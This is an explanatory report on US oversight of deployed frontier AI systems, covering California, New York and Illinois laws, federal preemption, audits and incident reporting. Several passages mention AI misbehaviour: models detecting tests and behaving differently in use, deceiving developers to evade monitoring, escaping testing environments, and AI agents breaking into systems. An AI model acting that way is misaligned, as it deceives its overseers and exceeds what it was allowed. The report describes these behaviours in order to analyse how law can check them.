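# Who Assesses AI Systems After Release in the United States: State Laws, Federal Agencies and the Division Between Them

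## What it means to assess a system in use, and who has the authority to do it

State governments, federal agencies and AI companies share the work of judging whether AI systems in the United States are safe, and no general federal statute divides that work among them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which those laws define by the amount of computation used to train them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests some models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Congress is debating a national system, and the White House has tried to displace the state laws.

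A deployed system is an AI model, together with the software and tools around it, that people outside its development team are using. Much of the testing happens before the model goes on sale. Assessing the deployed system is harder because it can change a good deal after the last test.

### Why a test result goes out of date

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a CAISI report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It describes evaluations before release as valuable but limited, because most take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use.

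In an invented example, a company tests in January whether its new model could break into a computer network. Its testers build a practice network and set the model twenty break-in tasks. The model refuses most of them. On the rest it can only write instructions, because it has no way to run commands, and it completes none. The company's limit was two completed tasks, so the model passes and goes on sale as a help-desk assistant.

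In March the company updates the model to make it better at long programming jobs. In April a customer connects it to a tool that runs commands on live machines. In May a hospital group starts using it to maintain its network, which nobody anticipated in January, and someone posts a prompt online that gets around most of its refusals. In June the testers repeat the twenty tasks on the system as customers now run it, and it completes seven. The January result was correct, but for a model and setting that are no longer in use.

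Different people know about each of these changes. The company knows about its own update and can retest before shipping it, but it may never hear about the hospital. An earlier study of company transparency, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found that developers do not know how their models are used unless the businesses deploying them monitor that use and report back. A rule requiring a new test after every update would therefore catch the change in March but miss those in April and May. Repeating the January test on the model without the command tool would also understate the danger.

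Testing before release can miss weaknesses that a model already has. A model can respond differently to the same request on different occasions, so a test only samples its behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests will miss it about nine times in ten, while a service handling a million requests a day will produce about a hundred cases daily. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, which, as Rao and colleagues note, raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. A pass from such a model may have been weak evidence of how it behaves in use, even at the time of the test.

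### Tests, audits and investigations

An audit is an outside check of whether a developer has complied with the law or with its own safety framework, the written plan that explains how it will find and reduce catastrophic risks. The auditor in the example would use mostly records and interviews to find out whether the company promised to retest after major updates, whether it did so in March, and who approved the result. This would not establish whether the system is dangerous. The company could pass the audit even if the system at the hospital could still break into networks, and a company that skipped half its promised tests could be selling a harmless model.

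An investigation starts from an event. Suppose the hospital's system deletes patient records in July. An investigator has to establish what the system did, in what order and why, and needs the logs from that day, including logs that the hospital holds and the developer does not. An incident report establishes less, since it is usually the company's own account of what happened. A law can require such reports without giving anyone the job of checking them.

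In practice people use these words loosely. A California bill on auditors, AB 1405, defines a "covered audit" as one that state law requires "of an AI system or model", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Such an audit could involve testing the model, checking the company's compliance, or both. Legislators do separate these functions when they write legal duties. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared three state bills as they stood in July 2025. Michigan's would have required a yearly compliance audit but no incident reports, while California's and New York's would have required incident reports but no audit.

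Monitoring is the repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use, and it can supply evidence for all of this work. Even specialists have not settled where it fits. One participant in the CAISI workshops asked how monitoring differed from an audit.

### The five questions

Five questions are enough to describe any arrangement for judging a deployed system:

1. **Who assesses?** It may be the developer, a firm that the developer pays, a government office, or a private body that answers to the government.
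2. **What do they assess?** The subject may be the bare model, the deployed system, the company's conduct or a particular event.
3. **When?** Some assessments come once, before release. Others follow a calendar, a significant change or an accident.
4. **With what access?** An assessor may have only the product that customers see, or may also have usage logs, training data, internal documents and staff.
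5. **With what power to act?** An assessor might be able to publish a finding, impose a fine, order a repair or stop the system. Some can do none of these.

An assessor's level of access can by itself determine whether an assessment succeeds. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to detect a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. On timing, one workshop participant complained that outside evaluations are often "one-off events", which suits a product that stays the same better than one that changes every few weeks.

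The workshops also left open one participant's question about power: "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For some models, there may be nobody who can, because the company has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Other people can then run their own copies, and an order to the company can't recall them.

### Where legal authority comes from

A state does not need a grant of power from the federal government to inspect AI companies. States have a general authority, called the police power, to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. *Police Power* (2006) explains that the Tenth Amendment reserves this power to the states, though they must use it within the limits of the federal Constitution.

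The federal government has no equivalent general power and must rely on particular ones. For AI, the most useful is Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states. In *United States v. Darby*, quoted in Justia's *Federal Police Power*, the Supreme Court called that power "complete in itself" and held that states can neither enlarge nor shrink it by using or neglecting their own powers. Companies routinely sell AI models across state lines, so Congress could almost certainly regulate them. Federal and state governments can also regulate the same thing at once, as they already do with food, drugs and workplace safety. In most such cases, according to LSU Law's *The Police Power*, courts enforce the stricter law.

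That sharing lasts only as long as Congress allows it. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, and the resulting displacement of state law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, distinguishes two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied when courts infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose.

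Implied preemption takes several forms. In field preemption, federal rules are so thorough that they leave the states no room to add anything, which courts have found in nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals. Federal law also preempts a state law if nobody could obey both, as would happen if a state ordered a developer to publish test results that a federal statute required it to keep secret. The Supreme Court has held that a company need not resolve such a conflict by withdrawing its product from sale. Finally, federal law preempts a state law that obstructs what Congress set out to achieve, for example if Congress set an upper limit on the testing that developers must do and a state demanded more.

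Congress can also set a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves states free to require more. One way to do this is with a savings clause, which protects certain state laws from preemption. Much depends on the clause's wording, and court rulings are hard to predict. Adkins and colleagues note that an express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption of state laws it fails to mention. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional police powers unless its purpose was "clear and manifest", but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law, and lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly that applies.

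Even without a conflicting federal statute, opponents of state AI laws can turn to the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down some state laws for burdening interstate trade. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument in September 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thinks it is unlikely to succeed against the best-known state laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court was mainly concerned with laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders, which the main AI laws do not do. *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) does let judges strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but a court would have to overrule a legislature's judgement that AI safety rules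 are worth that burden. Bullock expects judges to decline, though he accepts that a state would probably lose if it exempted its own developers and burdened everyone else's.

An executive order is a written directive, mostly to federal officials. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that it has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president can generally revoke it. An executive order cannot by itself preempt a state law. A federal regulation can, as Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, told Vermont's legislature, but the issuing agency needs authority from Congress. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the *Federal Register*, therefore works by instructing federal agencies.

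### From the Biden order to the failed moratorium

President Biden made the first broad federal attempt on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Federal Register*, 2023). Its main duty on developers relied on the Defense Production Act, through which Congress had already given presidents power to direct industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require continuing reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until Commerce adopted a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

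Companies had to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws. Developers would do most of the assessing and send the results to Commerce. The order's opening principles mentioned "post-deployment performance monitoring", but the reporting section did not require companies to tell the government how a model behaved once customers were using it, and it did not empower the government to hold back a release. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Later state bills also used computing thresholds, which *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces back to the Biden order.

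California's legislature had meanwhile tried a much stronger measure, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training began, build in a way to shut the model down, and report incidents within 72 hours. *SB 1047* barred the release of a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", and required a yearly audit by an outside firm from January 2026. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the developers. The bill thus provided answers to all five questions, including the one about power.

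Many people also opposed the bill. Phillips-Robins and Singer trace the controversy to several provisions, including new legal liability for developers, a duty on cloud computing firms to monitor their customers' AI development, and the shutdown requirement, which worried people who publish open models. Critics also thought that a fixed computing threshold would become outdated.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

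That was a fair description of the bill, but it is less clear that a law could have done what Newsom wanted. Regulators can measure a model's size and cost before release, but the uses of a general-purpose model emerge afterwards, often without the developer's knowledge, as with the hospital in the example. A rule based on use would have needed a way to find out how models were being used, and Newsom proposed none in his veto message. He was open to state regulation, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it was based on evidence.

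In 2025 Congress came close to taking that option away. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have preempted state rules without setting a federal safety standard or providing a federal assessor to take the states' place. Supporters wanted to spare companies a patchwork of rules. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the measure in the Senate, that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". State lawmakers and safety advocates called the measure a gift to companies that wanted to avoid accountability.

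Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. A majority of Republican governors signed a letter against it. Some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), also disliked the risk to popular grants for internet access. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on child safety and privacy, reached a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain laws. The deal collapsed during the final round of amendments, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, and Blackburn joined Democrats in moving to strike the moratorium. The Senate struck it on July 1, 2025 by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill in June, while Congress was still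 debating the moratorium.

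## California and New York: developers assess themselves and report to the state

The Senate's vote left California and New York free to continue legislating on AI. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to pass. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They replaced much of the original text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amending bill, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate,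 2026), also postponed the law's start to January 1, 2027.

In both states the developer assesses its own models, publishes an account of what it did, and reports certain matters to a state office. An outside assessor takes part only if the developer chooses to involve one.

### How the outside audit dropped out

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of academics to propose a different approach. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their models' risks and that outside parties assess those risks. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. It advised that any threshold in the law be easy to update.

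State Senator Scott Wiener built the report's "trust, but verify" approach into SB 53 in July 2025. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the bill as the country's first transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. A draft from later that summer would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the Assembly removed that requirement when it amended the bill on September 5. New York's legislators had already dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, which included a yearly independent audit when its sponsors introduced it in 2025 but not when the legislature passed it that June.

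A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". Both laws address outside assessors only through disclosure requirements. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and at each release it must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The laws don't set evaluator qualifications, minimum access or a test of independence. They also omit the legal protection for independent researchers.

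There is a reasonable case for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. Companies have much of the expertise, so requiring them to publish what they do gives legislators evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* also says that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. SB 53 does little to support this verification, because it lets the state collect a company's statements and punish false ones but gives no office access to a model.

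### Which developers and which risks

The two laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad range of data using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original RAISE Act, like SB 1047, also required that training cost more than $100 million, but neither final law has a cost test. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

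Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law, as the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's definition also excludes them. In the earlier help-desk example, neither the hospital group nor the customer who connected the model to live machines would have any obligation to the state under these laws.

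Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
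- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Risks do not count if they come from information already public in much the same form or from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

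These definitions leave out much of what might make a system in use untrustworthy. A chatbot that gave slightly wrong medical advice to thousands of people could do great harm without any single incident. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, and SB 53 does the same, though it imposes much lighter duties. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might also become dangerous, and that this might need another law.

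### What developers must publish and send

Most of the paperwork goes on the company's own website. The state receives the rest.

| Document | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Company website | Company website |
| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Company website | Company website |
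| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | Large frontier developers | Not required | Office in the Department of Financial Services, at least every two years |

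The safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models its own staff use. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording might help the state in a case against a company with a vague framework.

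Neither state sets a maximum level of risk for a model. Each company sets its own limits in its framework, and breaking that framework is a violation, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. The company can also change its framework. Suppose the framework rules out releasing any model that completes more than two of twenty break-in tasks, and a new model completes three. Under the text of either law, the company could raise the limit to five without state approval and release the model, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

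The transparency report is due by the time a company releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Companies may put this information in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

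The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. In the help-desk example, the developer would therefore judge whether its March update required a new report. The customer's decision in April to connect the model to live machines would not require one.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which sometimes starts long before release. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer sets the alternative schedule and informs the state, while in New York the state office must agree to it. Developers have no such regular duty for released models. After release, a developer need not report again until it substantially modifies the model or has a critical safety incident.

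### What counts as an incident

Both laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. In the first, someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

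The threshold for reporting is high. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was physically hurt. In the earlier example, where the hospital's system deleted patient records, the developer would probably have had nothing to report unless a patient was harmed. It would also have had to learn of the deletion from the hospital, which has no duty to tell it.

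California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its determination. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require disclosure within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police.

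The reporting forms require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. Neither law requires the developer to hand over logs or explain how it fixed the problem, although New York's office may make rules requiring more information after an incident.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, requested advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that large developers had recently reported. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Under the present definition, a developer must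 report such an escape only if it causes physical injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

California law gives the state one source of information that the company doesn't control, which is its employees. A frontier developer may not silence or punish an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and normally share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

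An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

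A California court can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so publicity may worry it more than the money. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under either act. Neither act provides for an order to delay a release or withdraw a model.

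### The offices that receive the reports

The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the state's reports. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which belongs to the office's Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a confidential portal for developers and the public. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government.

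The office has few other powers. SB 53 does not let it demand further documents, question a company's staff, inspect a company or test a model. The law also does not create a specialist unit or set a number of staff. The office has been acquiring some expertise, and Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

The New York State Senate bill goes further by creating a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and charging its costs to the large frontier developers. Those developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share. The statement must give names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the bill does not mention any power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe.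 A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The New York office can also write rules, which the California office can do only for a narrow purpose concerning federal standards. New York's rules can add reporting or publication requirements and require developers to submit their frameworks. The law's wording covers information, so a rule imposing outside testing would invite a legal challenge. Staff in either state could try a model that is on sale, as any customer can, but neither law gives them the logs, internal versions or training records that a serious evaluation might need.

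Little public information exists on how SB 53 has worked since January 2026. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services has to produce its first anonymised summary of incidents, and the attorney general has to do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have filed many incident reports or none. A fine would be easier to see, because the attorney general has to go to court for it. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July break-in by the company's AI agents. That same month, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed, among other things, to get enough information about serious incidents to the government. New York's first yearly report is not due until 2028.

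### Meeting the state's duty through a federal standard

Both laws let a developer replace one of its state duties with a federal one. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal text must deal with catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats it as complying with SB 53's section on incident reporting as long as it meets that standard. A developer that falls short of the federal standard violates state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer qualifies.

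The substitution covers only incident reports, so developers must still publish a safety framework and transparency reports. California could receive less information, though, because the federal standard need not require developers to report to the state. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its office copies of their federal reports when they submit them.

A guidance document can qualify as the federal standard, so the standard might be voluntary for everyone else. A developer that opted into it would then face state penalties for not following it. This could give voluntary federal standards some force without an act of Congress, but only if a federal agency first wrote one with suitable reporting terms.

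SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore displace part of the state law by contract, for example by requiring a developer to keep certain information secret. The amended RAISE Act has no such clause.

### Models below the threshold

These duties may apply to fewer models than legislators expected. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

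Whether they fall outside the laws depends on which stages of training count. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In later stages, including reinforcement learning, it learns to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. California and New York count all of these stages, using identical wording that covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A figure for pretraining alone would have left the question open, but Anthropic's includes the later stages, according to a clarification on X. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported the clarification the next day.

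On that basis, most of the 2026 Claude models do not appear to be frontier models in law. Some doubt remains about models built by training an older one further. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a first version and another 2 × 10²⁵ to turn it into a second. The second version is far below the threshold if only the new training counts, but the statutory wording seems to require including the first version's training, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and means the second version is covered. It is unclear from the reported clarification which way Anthropic counted. Neither statute mentions the computation a company uses to run one model to produce training material for another.

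Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, since a single model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the disclosure was consistent with the company's Mythos and Fable models having exceeded the threshold. But most of the duties apply to individual models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report or report a critical safety incident for a Claude model below the threshold. California "encouraged" developers to report incidents with smaller models, but New York did not include that provision. If a company promised in its published framework to cover all its models, a state might still try to fine it for breaking the promise. A court could well reject the fine, because both laws define the framework in terms of catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

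California's whistleblower chapter is an exception because it refers to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size. A safety employee at Anthropic could therefore report a danger from a small Claude model and still be protected. An employee at a company that had never begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have no protection under SB 53, because the company would not be a frontier developer.

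The problem is likely to grow as training methods improve. In Nesov's rough illustration, if an earlier model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods need only a third as many for the same result, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶, and the laws apply only above that number. The laws also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. By Nesov's figures, one new generation of chips performs 4.4 times as many operations at low precision as at a higher precision. Two companies could therefore use the same chips for the same amount of time, and only one of them would exceed the threshold.

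Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's count of training operations. Nesov first estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in their initial training, then considered a figure about a quarter as large after the disclosure. Neither law expressly requires a developer to report its total, although New York's office could perhaps ask for it in the disclosure statement.

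California planned for its threshold to become outdated by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, taking into account whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to amend the law to adopt them. New York's office may suggest amendments in its yearly reports, but its power to make rules for carrying out the act does not clearly extend to changing the act's definitions.

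A lower threshold would cover the missing models again for a while, along with many harmless ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan values it as a research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A legal threshold based on it alone would miss abilities that a model gained in that stage, which the present count is at least meant to capture. Legislators could instead extend the approach of the whistleblower chapter and apply the other duties to every general-purpose model from a frontier developer. That would cover Anthropic's smaller models but require more paperwork for weak ones, and it would still miss a new company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

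### California reconsiders outside testing

A year after dropping the audit from SB 53, California began to bring back outside assessors. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will certify private "independent verification organizations" to review AI models and systems for safety risks. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. His order gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the application rules for verification organizations and until December 1, 2027 to complete the first steps on auditors.

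These laws help create a supply of assessors, but large developers do not yet have to give them access. The same order asked for advice on whether to require that. Under one option, verification organizations would work inside large developers' labs and conduct periodic audits and evaluations. Under another, they would check the safety frameworks and reports that companies now write themselves. The order also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that this revived part of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

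The recommendations, delivered in November, went further. They would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. This would give California an outside assessor that kept testing systems after release. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power SB 53 does not provide, and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. These changes would need new legislation. By November, Illinois legislators had already voted for a yearly outside audit.

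## Illinois: a yearly audit by an outside firm

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes most of its definitions and duties from California and New York, and adds the yearly outside audit that legislators in both states had dropped. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

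### Who hires the auditor, and when

Only large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts and pay their share of the state's costs. Whistleblower protections begin the same day. The duty to publish a safety framework begins in 2028, as do the audits. The act gives no separate date for incident reports or for transparency reports at release, so both duties appear to start in 2027. However, the law firm Akerman says the act's "core requirements", including transparency reports, start in 2028.

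The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hired its first auditor late in 2028 might not publish a report until 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring AI specialists. It would not need a licence or the state's approval. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the firm, pays it and can replace it the next year, which gives the firm a reason to please the developer. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a developer while also selling it advice.

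### What the auditor checks

In a compliance audit, the auditor lists the company's promises and legal duties, then requests records that show whether it met each one. If the company promised in its framework to run a hacking test before every release, the auditor might pick three releases and look for the test logs, their dates and the name of the person who approved the results. Interviews can show whether staff followed the written procedure. The auditor then has to decide how much any gaps matter.

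Under the Illinois act, the auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. By contrast, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, outside assessors can typically use only the public interface through which customers' software reaches a model.

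The act does not mention access to the model itself or specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. An auditor might want to rerun a test to confirm a recorded result, and the developer might answer that the log is enough. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers could at least find out whether the auditor reviewed only documents.

The act limits the audit to the section containing the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and honest statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents to the state and the whistleblower rules are outside that section, though the auditor could still check whether the company followed the incident procedure in its own framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations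 under the act.

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, give the reasons for them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have the authority they need. The lead auditor must sign the report.

Legislators did not define "substantially complied." If a company's framework requires forty tests and the company skips one, an auditor might treat that as substantial compliance, or as a material deviation if the skipped test concerned biological weapons. But a large developer can be fined for any failure to follow its own framework, so it could pass its audit and still be breaking the law.

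### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. As in California and New York, the developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security material, but it must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

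The two state offices can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. The act does not require developers to give the state an unredacted report. Legislators seem to have expected the state to have some, though, because one clause exempts any it holds from public records requests. The attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

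A bad audit result carries no automatic penalty. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek fines for skipping the audit, breaking the framework, misleading the public or failing to report an incident. As in New York, these fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. After a hearing, the agency can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement. The law gives neither office the power to delay a release or withdraw a model.

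The audit makes a case easier to start, because in Illinois a company that has broken its framework may have to publish a signed report describing the breach. In California, the attorney general has to find the evidence, perhaps from a whistleblower. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith, including engineers outside the safety team.

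### The conditions on a federal substitute

Illinois, California and New York all let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of meeting state duties, but only Illinois requires that standard to make large developers undergo independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights this condition as new. The federal audits would have to cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit largely leaves out.

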